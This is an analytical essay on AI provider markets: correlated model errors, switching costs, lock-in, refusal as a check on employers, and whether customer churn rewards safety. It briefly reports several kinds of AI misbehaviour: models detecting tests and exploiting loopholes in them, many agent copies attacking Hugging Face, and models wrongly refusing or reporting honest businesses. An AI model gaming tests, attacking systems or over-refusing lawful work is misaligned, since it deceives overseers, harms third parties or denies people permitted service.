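A retailer worried about monoculture could divide its work among several providers, or ask one provider's model to check another's. Whether this helps depends on how different the models are. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined answers to multiple-choice questions from more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. Independent judges would probably also match more than 33% of the time, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, but perhaps not as often as 60%.

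After adjusting for other features, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than other pairs. More accurate models also tended to make more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. This makes it harder for a customer to find models that are both among the best and independent of each other.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview (0.75 multiplied by itself 20 times). When each firm picked one of 20 language models at random to do the ranking, about 20% received none, though some of them may have been unsuited to the job. In a second simulation, where each firm could hire only one person, firms that shared a single model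 hired the best applicants less often than firms that used a mix, but firms did best when they all used recent models, which were accurate though similar. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when every firm used the same model, because a few favoured applicants had more offers to choose from.

The effective-number formula shows how little a second or third provider adds. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven companies to decide how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. The correct answer was the one most people in a group of 100 had chosen. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.18 independent votes. A second method, which does not assume that every pair is equally correlated, gave 2.16.

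Choosing only the best model from each of the seven companies lowered the effective number to 1.93, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard items. The most similar pair, Claude and Gemini, came from different companies. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the roughly 0.02% expected if their errors had been independent. A retailer that pays a refund because three providers' models all approve it therefore has less assurance than it might think.

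Larger panels do little better. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 models supplied about two effective votes on similar tasks. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found fewer than three among 17 models that interpret images, although the correlation was lower between model families (0.53) than within them (0.67). *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

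Models can all fail at once even when the correlation between any two of them is low. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and the errors of any two are uncorrelated. If the three are fully independent, all of them are wrong on one question in eight. But if either exactly one model or all three are wrong on every question, and the four possible combinations are equally likely, all of them are wrong on one question in four. Comparing the models two at a time would not distinguish these cases.

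In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found this problem in practice by giving 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), compared with the 2.3% expected from the correlations between pairs of models. The size of this gap is uncertain because 17 is a small number. In a smaller pool of 15 models, a gap remained even when Chen kept only one model from each provider.

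Several providers could still help if a customer knew which model to trust on each question. *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing a few general models with thousands of specialised ones. "Judge" models would assess each specialist's strengths, and software called a router would send each request to the right one. Several of the paper's authors work at Martian, a company that builds routers. The paper appeals to Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that a majority vote among better-than-chance voters becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. But the theorem requires independent voters, and Kohli's judges were far from independent.

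Chen's results on routing are also discouraging. On one mix of questions, a perfect router would have raised accuracy from 92.3% to 96.7% by choosing a correct model whenever there was one. The routers he tested achieved almost none of this gain, because the wording of a question gave little sign of which model would get it right. Specialised models might differ more clearly than the general ones he tested, so these results do not refute the proposal. Li and colleagues also found that swapping one or two strong but redundant models for weaker ones made small panels more diverse without making them less accurate. A customer who wants independence should therefore compare the mistakes models make, not the number of companies that supply them.

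A second provider protects a retailer from faults specific to the first, such as an outage or a bad update, but much less from mistakes that all the leading models make. These studies measured wrong answers, though, and models that fail on the same legal questions need not take the same unauthorised actions. Providers choose their own safeguards, so safety failures may be more or less correlated across models than wrong answers are.

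### The case for the fleet

A fix spreads through a fleet for the same reasons a fault does. When a provider corrects the model that accepted the porch story, every copy stops accepting it. Retraining 1,000 workers would take much longer, some would forget the lesson, and the retailer would have to teach it to each new employee.

A retailer can also test a model on thousands of invented refund claims before using it, and expect the copies to behave in much the same way. It can't do this with people it has not yet hired. Such tests are less reassuring for rare and dangerous behaviour, because models can sometimes detect that they are being tested and, as Bengio and colleagues report, now exploit loopholes in the tests more often.

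Software can keep fuller records than people do, and investigators can sometimes rerun it. In the pymetrics study, Bommasani and colleagues calculated what would have happened if every applicant had applied for every position. They found that each applicant would have received a recommendation from at least one model. No one could ask hiring managers at 156 companies to reconsider more than three million people. The researchers could do this calculation only because the vendor gave them access, which a provider's customers may not have.

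People also fail together more often than the comparison with copies suggests. Workers may learn the same errors from a course, or do the same wrong thing because they follow the same order. At the American bank Wells Fargo, thousands of employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts that customers had not asked for. Kohli estimated that ten human judges were worth only 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones. Workers in an ordinary workforce are probably even less independent, because he simulated the panels by drawing answers from a pool of people who had no boss or office culture in common.

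But human failings are often unevenly spread. Bommasani and colleagues (2022) cite a finding that 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in decisions about whom to interview. An applicant who met bias at one firm could hope for better treatment at another, but she would have had less reason to hope if all the firms had used the same biased model.

A fleet may well be the safer choice for routine work, because frequent faults come to light quickly and one repair removes them everywhere. It compares less favourably when faults are rare but have severe consequences, since many copies may already have acted before anyone notices a problem.

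### Refusal as a check on the employer

An employer who wants to do something wrong on a large scale has usually needed many people to help. Any of them can refuse, resign or tell the authorities. Workers, like customers, have what Hirschman called exit and voice, and they often know more than customers do about what the company is doing.

Suppose a retailer's managers decide to deny valid refunds, and the plan needs the cooperation of 50 employees. If each employee independently has a 5% chance of reporting the plan, the chance that at least one reports it is about 92%. The managers must worry about this even if all 50 would have kept quiet. If they instead give the same instruction to 50 copies of a model that has a 5% chance of being the kind that objects, the chance of an objection is only about 5%.

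Much more is at stake when the employer is a government or an army. In March 1920, a coup in Berlin collapsed within days after officials refused to cooperate and workers went on strike. The plotters held the government buildings but couldn't run the country without them. If AI systems did most of that work, whoever controlled the systems might no longer need anyone's consent. With only a few providers, few people would be able to give the systems orders or block those orders.

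The best objection is that human refusal is a weak check and that models could be a stronger one. Workers need their wages, fear their managers and often tell themselves that an order must be legal. At Wells Fargo, the false accounts continued for years even though some employees complained. A provider could train a model to refuse plainly unlawful orders, and every copy, having no wages to lose, would then refuse them. A dishonest retailer might find it much harder to break the law with these models than with its former staff.

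This is a good reply where the employer is a customer, because a customer doesn't control how the provider trained the model. It works less well where the employer is the provider, or a government that can give the provider orders. Either could have the model trained to obey instead of refuse, and the copies can't resign in protest. The provider's employees could still object, but they are far fewer than the workers the model replaces. With an open-weight model, even a customer may be able to remove the refusals through further training.

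Training can also fail by accident, and many copies of a model may then go along with something harmful, as hundreds of OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The opposite error would spread just as widely. A model that mistook a lawful practice for fraud might refuse to work for thousands of honest businesses, or report them all to the police. Providers therefore have some reason to be cautious about letting models report their users, even though models that can't report lack an ability that human workers have.

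So AI labour could preserve the check that refusal provides, but only if someone deliberately built it into the models and people outside the provider could confirm that it was still there. Having several providers may help more with refusal than with ordinary errors, because companies choose what their models should refuse but don't choose their models' blind spots. One company may keep a refusal that another drops under pressure. However, this variety would also let a customer with bad intentions look for the model that refuses least.

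## How customers switch providers, and how fast

A retailer that has lost confidence in its provider can usually send a first request to a rival's model the same day. Replacing the old model completely takes longer, and the delay depends on how much the retailer has built around it and how many people have to approve the new one.

### The steps of a switch

Suppose the retailer wants to move its support agent to another provider. Its programmers first open an account, put the new provider's address and access key into their software, and adjust the format of requests and replies. If the software already uses a gateway, they may only have to change the model's name in a settings file. Gateways lower switching costs because customers don't have to connect to each provider separately (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*). Customers of OpenRouter, the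 leading gateway, can also name a fallback model and set the conditions under which it takes over.

The programmers then revise the system prompt and the tool definitions, which describe each action the agent can take and the information that action needs, such as an order number and an amount for a refund. The same wording can have different effects on different models. For example, the old model might respond to an instruction to offer refunds "where appropriate" by asking for a photograph of the damage first, while the new one issues the refund immediately.

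The retailer can then run both models on past complaints and compare the results with what its staff decided. Suppose the old model mishandles 2% of complaints and the new one 3%. In a test on 500 complaints, the old model would make about 10 errors and the new one about 15, a gap that chance could easily produce. With 5,000 complaints, they would make about 100 and 150, a gap that chance would rarely produce. The retailer will probably also send a small share of live complaints to the new model before moving the rest.

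Some customers have fine-tuned their model, which means training it further on their own examples. A customer that switches keeps its examples, but the adjusted parameters of a closed model stay on the old provider's servers. The customer has to repeat the fine-tuning with the new provider, if that provider offers it, and then rerun its tests.

The retailer's lawyers and security staff check where the new provider will store shoppers' messages, how long it will keep them and whether it may train on them. Buying through a cloud platform the retailer already uses can shorten this review, because much of the paperwork is in place.

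The retailer also has to move or abandon anything it has left with the old provider, such as prepaid credit, uploaded documents and records of past conversations. It loses its prompt cache too, though this is a smaller loss. Providers charge much less for text they have recently processed and stored, such as a long system prompt, and a new provider has to process that text from the beginning.

The table gives rough times for three customers. They are illustrations, not measurements.

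| Step | Programmer changing coding tools | Retailer changing its support agent | Bank changing a model that reads loan documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | 10 minutes | 1 day | 1 week |
| Prompts and tool definitions | 20 minutes | 1 week | 3 weeks |
| Tests | 30 minutes | 2 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Fine-tuning | None | None | 4 weeks |
| Security and legal review | None | 2 weeks | 12 weeks |
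| Contract and stored context | None | 1 week | 4 weeks |
| **Total** | **1 hour** | **About 6 weeks** | **30 weeks** |

The programmer switches quickly because her code sits on her own computer, where a rival tool can read it as soon as she installs it. She can judge the results herself and needs nobody's permission. She can also keep paying for the old tool in case the new one disappoints her.

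The bank's engineers have harder technical work, but much of the delay comes from people who must convince themselves, and perhaps a regulator, that the new model is fit for lending decisions. If the lawyers reviewed the provider while the engineers worked, the switch would take 18 weeks instead of 30. A bank that had already approved a second provider could switch even faster.

### When a switch is worth making

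A customer moves when the gain it expects over its planning period exceeds the switching cost. If g is the expected gain per month, T the number of months the customer plans for, and C the switching cost, it moves when

g × T > C

Suppose the retailer spends $20,000 a month on its model, a rival would do the same work for $17,000, and switching would cost $30,000, mostly in staff time. The retailer would save $3,000 a month, so it should switch only if it expects the savings to last more than ten months.

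Rapid progress in AI therefore both encourages and discourages switching. A rival's new model may be much better than the one a customer uses now, but the customer may want to move again in a few months, which leaves less time to recover the cost of switching. A retailer with a gateway and automated tests might cut that cost to $10,000, and then even the six-month saving would justify the move.

Large customers have more reason to switch. A company that spends $2 million a month would save $300,000 a month from the same 15% difference in price. Its switching cost would be higher than the retailer's, but probably not 100 times higher.

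The gain, g, can be a lower price, better quality, fewer outages or less legal risk, but it includes only benefits the customer expects for itself. A retailer that fears being sued over leaked addresses will count a lower risk of that in g, but it has no commercial reason to count a hospital break-in that someone else carried out with the same model.

### New models and new providers

Many reports of fast switching describe customers who change models, and some of those customers stay with the same provider. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports that Vercel, which hosts web applications and runs a gateway, found that models have a half-life of about six weeks. If a model's use fell by half every six weeks, it would be at about 5% of its starting level after half a year. Most of the AI traffic Vercel recorded ran on models less than two months old.

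A half-life that short could occur even if no customer changed provider. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* reports that practically all paid use of Anthropic's models on OpenRouter moves to the newest one within two months. A retailer that upgrades this way still has to adjust its prompts and run its tests, but it keeps its account, contract and legal approval, so it avoids the steps that take regulated firms the longest.

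When a provider retires an old model, its customers have to move to another one. This is a good time for a rival to approach them, because changing provider adds only the work of adapting to a new interface, completing a review and agreeing a contract.

Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, used daily usage data for 249 models on OpenRouter from January to April 2025 to study how three new releases affected rival models. Use of each new model jumped and then levelled off within a few weeks. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly fell, while use of models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta showed no obvious change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash soon overtook all the models he compared it with, but their use did not fall at the same time. Use of Gemini 2.5 Pro also grew with no obvious fall in use of other models, though at first customers could use only a free,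 limited version.

These comparisons are reliable only if nothing else important happened at the time of each release. If a large app had joined OpenRouter in the same week, it could have hidden a loss or created an apparent gain. The results cover only three releases, so they suggest a pattern but don't establish one.

Market shares are a poor measure of switching in a growing market. Suppose one provider handles 50 of 100 requests a day. If new customers send another 100 requests a day to a rival, the first provider's share falls to 25%, although no customer has left it. OpenRouter's traffic rose from about 50 billion tokens a day to more than 250 billion during the three months Fradkin studied, so much of the movement in shares could have come from new work.

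Some of it surely came from customers who changed provider. Demirer and colleagues followed OpenRouter through 2025 and saw Anthropic, Google and xAI each take first place at some point. December's ten most-used models had about 60% of use that month, up from about 30% in September and none in February, before any of them came out. In programming, customers moved from one Claude model to the next until xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 overtook the Claude models. OpenRouter's customers are unusually young companies that have already done most of the technical work of switching, so a bank would move more slowly.

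Smith School of Business (2026) reports a similar pattern among mobile app users. A study of worldwide data from May 2023 to December 2025 found that every major release enlarged the market, with little sign that companies took users from one another. But people who use a free assistant on their phone can add another at no cost, so this is weak evidence about businesses.

Businesses don't always adopt the strongest model quickly. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* found that Anthropic's Fable 5, which Ramp considered the best model released up to then, accounted for only 6% of tokens in its first month. According to Fortune (2026), frontier models' share of usage fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. Customers can also switch to less capable models, and the easiest switch may be to a cheaper model from the same provider.

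### Using several providers at once

Multihoming means using several providers at the same time. Economists who study AI also apply the word to using several models, even when one provider makes them all, and the two can differ a good deal.

Demirer and colleagues studied records of what individual firms used on Microsoft's Azure cloud between July 2023 and June 2025. The share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% to nearly 50%, but most of these firms sent more than 90% of their work to a single model. The researchers concluded that most were experimenting with other models rather than relying on different ones for different tasks. A substantial minority used a second model for at least 15% of their work.

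OpenAI's models were the only ones widely used on Azure in those years. A firm that used a large OpenAI model for drafting and a small one for sorting emails would count as using several models, though it depended on one provider, so the records could overstate how many firms used several providers. They could also understate the number, because they omit anything a firm bought elsewhere, such as a direct subscription to Anthropic.

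Fradkin found heavy use of several models within four popular apps. Users of two coding tools, Cline and Roo Code, favoured Claude 3.7 Sonnet but also used Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's models heavily. This shows that customers as a group disagree about which model is best, though each programmer might still use only one.

Surveys give much higher figures. A report by F5 found that organisations rely on seven models on average and that 52% link or coordinate several, according to International Business Times' *The AI World Keeps Shifting* (2026). F5 sells software for managing network and AI traffic, so it has a commercial interest in customers needing help with many models. An average of seven is also consistent with Demirer and colleagues' findings if organisations use six of the seven very little.

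A retailer that sends 5% of its work to a second provider may have done enough to prepare for a switch. Its programmers have connected the interface, its lawyers have approved the contract and its staff have some experience with the new model. It still has to test the model on the rest of its work and make sure the provider can handle the volume. How firms divide their work between providers at a given time is therefore an imperfect guide to how fast they could leave one.

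Routers let customers split even a single task between models. Ramp describes a coding agent that made 58 turns with a cheaper model, Luna, and the last five with a more capable one, Sol. The router kept both models' prompt caches in use, which avoided the cost of processing the same text again.

### How strongly customers respond to price

Estimates so far suggest that a small price increase doesn't drive many customers away on a gateway, even though they can easily compare prices there and change models with almost no technical work.

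Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, used weekly data on 53 models from August 2025 to February 2026. Providers seldom changed the price of an individual model, so he grouped the models into 20 products, such as one provider's "flagship" or "value" models. The average price of a group can change when a new model joins it or when customers move within it. He then estimated an equation of this form for each product j:

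ln(sⱼ) − ln(s₀) = α ln(pⱼ) + σ ln(sⱼ|g) + other factors

Here sⱼ is the product's share of the market, s₀ is the share of people who use none of the 20 products, and pⱼ is the price. sⱼ|g is the product's share within its own group, either open-weight or closed models. The coefficient α measures how price affects demand. The coefficient σ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means customers who leave a product more often choose another from the same group. Because high demand can affect prices, Lisk used the number and quality of competing products to isolate the effect of price.

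He estimated α at −0.211 and σ at 0.78. Together they imply that a 1% increase in a product's price reduces its use by about 0.78% on average. When one product's price rises by 10%, use of another product of the same kind (closed or open-weight) grows by about 1.2%, but use of a product of the other kind grows by only 0.08%. A customer who leaves a closed model because of its price is thus much more likely to choose another closed model than an open-weight one.

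The gap between the two kinds of product is more reliable than the estimate of price sensitivity. Lisk had to assume what share of potential customers used none of the products, and he chose half. When he assumed one third instead, the price sensitivity estimate rose from 0.78% to 1.10%, but the gap hardly changed. When he assumed two thirds, the model failed because σ rose above 1.

Demirer and colleagues estimated a response of similar size among customers choosing between companies that host the same open-weight model. When a host raised its price by 1%, use of that host fell by about 1.1%. This result is more surprising because customers could get essentially the same model from any of the hosts. Some of the response came from OpenRouter's software, which chooses a host automatically for many customers, so people's own response may have been weaker.

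Customers evidently don't watch the market closely even when switching is easy. A programmer who chose a host in March may never compare hosts again. Fradkin noticed the same persistence in 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept its lead although Gemini 2.5 Pro cost less than half as much for input and scored higher on a well-known coding test (72.9% against 60.4%). He could not tell whether Claude was better in ways the test did not measure, worked better with particular tools, or had a stronger brand.

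### Anthropic's rise among American businesses

The best-known case of fast change is Anthropic's growth among businesses that use Ramp. The share of these businesses that had adopted Anthropic rose from about 9% in spring 2025 to 34.4% in April 2026, when it passed OpenAI's share. The table gives the later months of the series that Ramp published until May 2026.

| Month | Paid Anthropic (%) | Paid OpenAI (%) |
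|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 16.7 | 36.8 |
| January 2026 | 19.5 | 35.9 |
| March 2026 | 30.6 | 35.2 |
| April 2026 | 34.4 | 32.3 |

Anthropic's adoption rose from 24.4% in February to 30.6% in March, the largest monthly increase since Ramp began tracking it (Ramp, 2026). The March increase made up about a quarter of the year's growth.

Ramp changed its method in June 2026 to capture more of what large companies spend, so later figures can't be compared directly with earlier ones. Under the new method, Ramp put Anthropic at 41% and OpenAI at 39.5% for May. Ramp reported that Anthropic's figure rose 2.5 points from April, not the 6.6 points implied by the old April figure of 34.4%. Subtracting the reported changes from the May figures gives revised April figures of about 38.5% for Anthropic and 39.6% for OpenAI. Under the new method, Anthropic seems to have passed OpenAI in May rather than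 April.

Anthropic grew mostly without taking businesses away from OpenAI. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* found that 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI in January 2026. The share of all businesses paying both had doubled in a year, from 8% to 16%. Each company lost about 4% of its customers a month, and OpenAI's rate should have been higher if Anthropic had been drawing its customers away.

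At a cancellation rate of 4% a month, about 39% of customers would cancel within a year if all were equally likely to cancel (1 − 0.96¹²). Many of them may stop paying for AI altogether or come back later, so this figure does not measure switching between providers.

Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reports that 52% of the businesses that paid either Anthropic or OpenAI in April paid both. Combined with that month's adoption rates, this means that about 23% of all businesses paid both, and that roughly two thirds of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI, down from 79% in January. Ramp had suggested that this overlap would shrink if firms were trying out a second provider before settling on one.

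A change in first-time buyers could also explain the fall. *The Great AI Switching*, a personal website based on Ramp's card data, shows that Anthropic's share of businesses buying AI for the first time rose from 13% to 65% between March 2024 and February 2026, while OpenAI's fell from 82% to 32%. A business that starts with Anthropic adds to Anthropic's customers without having switched from OpenAI.

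Ramp also reports that 43% of Anthropic's customers "switched" from another provider. That figure probably includes businesses that kept using the other provider, since so many paid both companies. Anthropic overtook OpenAI within months, but the evidence suggests this came more from added subscriptions and new buyers than from customers leaving OpenAI.

### Claude Code and Codex

Programmers can react to a decline in quality within days, as they did in two episodes with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. In August and September 2025, programmers complained that Claude Code had become worse, and many wrote online that they had moved to its closest rival, OpenAI's Codex.

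In September 2025, Anthropic published its own account of the faults, describing three bugs in the systems that run its models. One sent some requests to servers set up for a different purpose. At first this affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but a routine change to the servers increased the share to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Another bug put stray Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third sometimes made the software discard the most likely next word.

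Anthropic denied some customers' suspicion that it had lowered quality to save computing power. It admitted that its tests had missed problems that users noticed, partly because the model often recovered from a single mistake. The faults affected only some users, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another, which slowed the diagnosis.

In the spring of 2026 programmers complained again, and in April Anthropic traced the trouble to three changes in the product. In early March it had reduced the amount of reasoning Claude Code did by default, to make answers arrive sooner. Later that month it tried to clear old reasoning from sessions idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it again at every later turn, which made the agent forgetful. In April it added an instruction to write more briefly, which made the code worse. Anthropic had reversed or repaired all three changes by 20 April. It restored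 the higher level of reasoning because users said they preferred it, so complaining had some effect, as well as switching providers.

Angry posts are a poor measure of how many programmers left. In Ramp's data, the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 6.2 percentage points in March 2026 and 3.8 points in April, the two months in which these faults occurred. The earlier episode didn't stop Anthropic's growth either. According to *The Great AI Switching*, OpenAI's share of first-time buyers fell from 77% to 68% in September 2025, just after Claude's worst weeks.

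Both accounts can be true. A company whose programmers moved to Codex for a month may have kept paying for Claude Code, and Ramp would still have counted it as an Anthropic customer. The faults of 2026 were in Claude Code and related products rather than in the API, so a retailer whose support agent called the model directly had no reason to leave. Spending data would be more informative than adoption data, because a customer can cut much of its spending without cancelling anything. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from metered use, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026).

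Businesses may also have had no better provider to switch to for the work they most wanted done. According to VentureBeat (2026), Ramp nevertheless warned in its report for May 2026 that rising costs, scarce computing power and pricing by the token made Anthropic's lead fragile.

### Whether lock-in is growing

Lock-in occurs when switching is difficult or expensive enough to keep customers with a provider they would otherwise leave. A simple API creates little lock-in because each request contains everything the model needs, so a customer can send the next one to another provider.

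Agents could change this. Suppose the provider stores the support agent's memory, including what each shopper complained about and which replies worked, and supplies the connections to the retailer's stock system, email and payments. A rival's agent might be better at answering complaints, but it would start without that memory, and the retailer would have to grant and check every permission again. Lisk suggests that providers may be keeping prices low partly to build this kind of dependence, though his data can't show whether they are.

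*Up the Stack*, an essay from AI as Normal Technology, argues that a company selling only access to a model may struggle to keep its prices up, because leading models are much alike and customers can switch easily. Providers can avoid this pressure by selling products built around the model, which the essay warns could lock businesses in. If this is right, the ease of switching today gives providers a reason to make it harder.

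Companies that sell other products already have some protection against customers switching. Google includes its Gemini models in its office software, and Microsoft does the same with its Copilot assistant. A business that wanted to drop the assistant might have to replace its email and document software too, or keep paying for a feature it no longer used.

Discounts for heavy use can also tie a customer to one provider. Suppose a company buys $1.25 million of work at list prices and pays $1 million after a 20% volume discount. If it moved a quarter of the work elsewhere and lost the discount, it would still pay the first provider $937,500. A rival would have to charge less than $62,500 for the moved work, or 80% below the list price, before the company saved anything. The company would find it easier to switch completely than to try a rival on part of its work.

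Such agreements don't seem to bind customers tightly. Kharazian talked to businesses that had signed or seen them, and reports that the customer has the stronger bargaining position and that the contracts are "not particularly restrictive". In autumn 2026 he also cited a study by his colleague Ryan Stevens, which he summarised as showing that it is getting easier for companies to switch between models. Ramp also found that the heaviest spenders on AI use several suppliers.

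Ramp has an interest in this conclusion because it launched a router in 2026 and, according to The Stack (2026), made it free for the rest of the year. Few of its customers seem to have used such tools before then, judging by how few paid a model-serving platform in August. Tools that make switching easy exist, but most businesses have yet to set them up.

Agents that work without supervision would probably create the strongest lock-in, but they appear to be less common than their sellers suggest. Kharazian and Stevens reasoned that such agents would work through the weekend, but found that Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its share of ordinary card purchases. Most AI use in their data still seems to begin with an employee at work, who could switch to a different tool. The comparison would miss any agents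 that only respond to shoppers' messages or that businesses run only on weekdays.

Lock-in could grow even if switching did not become more expensive. Tunguz, an investor who writes about software companies, compares the effort of changing AI tools to the activation energy that starts a chemical reaction. Customers make the effort while models are improving quickly, because the next one may be much better. If progress slowed, or if the leading models became nearly equal, customers would gain less by switching and fewer would do it. For the retailer that saved $3,000 a month by switching, a saving of only $500 a month would justify the move only if it cost less than $6,000 and the retailer expected to keep the new provider for a year.

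## When the threat of losing customers would make a provider safer

Customers who can leave within weeks have some power over a provider. The argument that this power will make the provider safer has five premises:

1. Customers learn that a failure has happened.
2. They attribute it to the right provider.
3. They care about it.
4. They have a safer alternative.
5. Enough of them leave, for long enough, that the provider loses more than prevention would have cost.

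A provider that expects all five premises to hold will pay for prevention before anything goes wrong. The premises are much more plausible for some failures than for others. Suppose that a provider's model stops responding for a day, taking the retailer's support agent offline, and that some months later a criminal uses the same model to break into a hospital's records.

The retailer learns of the outage within minutes, but it may never hear of the break-in, or may hear of it without learning that the criminal used AI. The provider is often better placed to know, because it can examine what people ask its model to do. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* describes a case from Anthropic's prospectus, in which the company said it had detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code against roughly 30 targets. Customers may find out about such misuse only if the provider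 tells them. A provider that expects to lose business by reporting misuse has a reason to keep quiet, so the threat of losing customers can undermine the first premise.

An outage usually has an obvious source, though the retailer may need to check whether its cloud platform or gateway is at fault. The break-in is harder to attribute, since the criminal may have used several models and the hospital may have neglected its own security. Customers may also blame providers in general and trust them all a little less, which gives them no reason to switch from one to another. Anthropic warns that a serious incident involving any frontier model could damage the whole industry's reputation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

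The retailer loses sales and staff time in the outage but nothing in the break-in. Its managers may still be appalled by the break-in or worry about what shoppers will think, but they can't justify switching providers by saying it would save the retailer money.

During the outage, the retailer can see that a rival's model is working, but not whether that model would have refused to help the criminal. If the rival has the same weakness, switching will cost the first provider money but leave hospitals no safer in the meantime.

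Whether the threat of losing customers makes a provider safer depends on how many would leave and what prevention costs. An outage gives every customer a reason to leave at once. It also cuts the provider's revenue while it lasts, because most customers pay by use, so the provider would want to prevent outages even if nobody could switch. After a break-in, only a few customers may leave, and the provider may decide it can afford to lose them.

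### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose customers have a 50% chance of learning about a safety failure and, if they do, an 80% chance of attributing it correctly. If both happen, the provider loses 5% of its business for half a year. Its yearly margin, meaning revenue minus the costs that disappear when customers leave, is $10 billion.

Expected loss = 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.5 × $10 billion = $100 million

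The 5% includes only customers who care about the failure, have a better provider to switch to, and actually switch.

A provider that considered nothing else would spend up to $100 million to prevent a failure that was otherwise certain. If the failure had a 10% chance of happening, the provider would spend up to $10 million.

Now suppose the failure is certain without a safeguard and would do $2 billion of harm to people who buy nothing from the provider. A safeguard costing $60 million would be worth buying for both the provider and everyone else. A safeguard costing $300 million would still prevent far more harm than it cost, but the provider would end up $200 million worse off by buying it.

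The table changes one factor at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Factor | Lower value | Expected loss | Higher value | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that customers learn (50%) | 10% | $20 million | 100% | $200 million |
| Chance of correct attribution (80%) | 20% | $25 million | 100% | $125 million |
| Share of business lost (5%) | 1% | $20 million | 20% | $400 million |
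| Length of the loss (half a year) | 1 month | $17 million | 2 years | $400 million |
| Yearly margin ($10 billion) | $5 billion | $50 million | $20 billion | $200 million |

None of these changes brings the provider's loss near $2 billion. Even if every customer learned of the failure and attributed it correctly, the expected loss would be $250 million. With the original chances of discovery and attribution, the provider would have to lose all its business for half a year for its expected loss to equal the harm.

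Because the factors multiply, several modest differences can produce a very large one. An outage that everyone notices and attributes correctly would cost the provider $250 million if 5% of its business left for half a year. For the hospital break-in, a 10% chance of discovery, a 50% chance of correct attribution and a 1% loss of business over the same period give an expected loss of $2.5 million, a hundredth as much.

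A $10 billion margin is plausible for a large provider. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was just under $17 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. At that rate, its adjusted operating profit would be about $7.4 billion a year. But Anthropic could lose more than its operating margin suggests because, as NDTV Profit points out, many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. If customers left and none of its costs fell, the relevant figure would be its whole yearly revenue of about $67 billion, and the expected loss would be about $670 million. If computing power were scarce enough that other customers were waiting for it, Anthropic could sell them the freed capacity and lose very little.

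### A model in which only customers pay for accidents

A provider can have a reason to invest in safety even if nobody blames it for accidents, because customers will pay more for a model that causes them fewer accidents. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses this incentive in a market with one provider and several competing firms. Its example is travel agencies that use a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers but the provider's does not.

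The provider first chooses n, the amount of safety training it does. Each firm then bargains with the provider over a fee, chooses k, the amount of extra safety training it does itself, and decides how much to sell. Everyone knows the choices made at earlier stages. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here a is the cost that would remain after perfect safety training, and b is the size of the accident costs that training can reduce. The exponent β measures how quickly training reduces these costs. If β is 0.5, a firm needs four times as much training to halve them. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1, which makes the provider's general training less useful to a firm than training on the firm's own data. Each unit of training costs the provider λₚ and a firm λ.

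Tsoy finds that every firm aims for the same total amount of safety training:

kₘ = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

A is the amount by which a firm's profit falls when its unit cost rises. If the provider does less than kₘ of the training, the firm does the rest. Extra training by the provider therefore replaces the firms' own training until the provider reaches kₘ, and the total rises only beyond that point.

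Competition leads the firms to invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit. A safer firm has lower costs and wins sales from its rivals, so part of its gain comes at their expense. If this is right, rivalry among retailers could make support agents safer even where all the retailers depend on the same provider.

The provider may invest too little, because it pays for all its training but receives only part of the benefit. Its share of a firm's gain depends on its bargaining power, φ, which lies between 0 and 1. If the firms pay a flat subscription and still do some training themselves, the provider's investment is proportional to φ^(1/(1−ρ)). With φ and ρ both at 0.5, the provider does a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry. The firms would be better off if they jointly paid it to do more, but each bargains separately.

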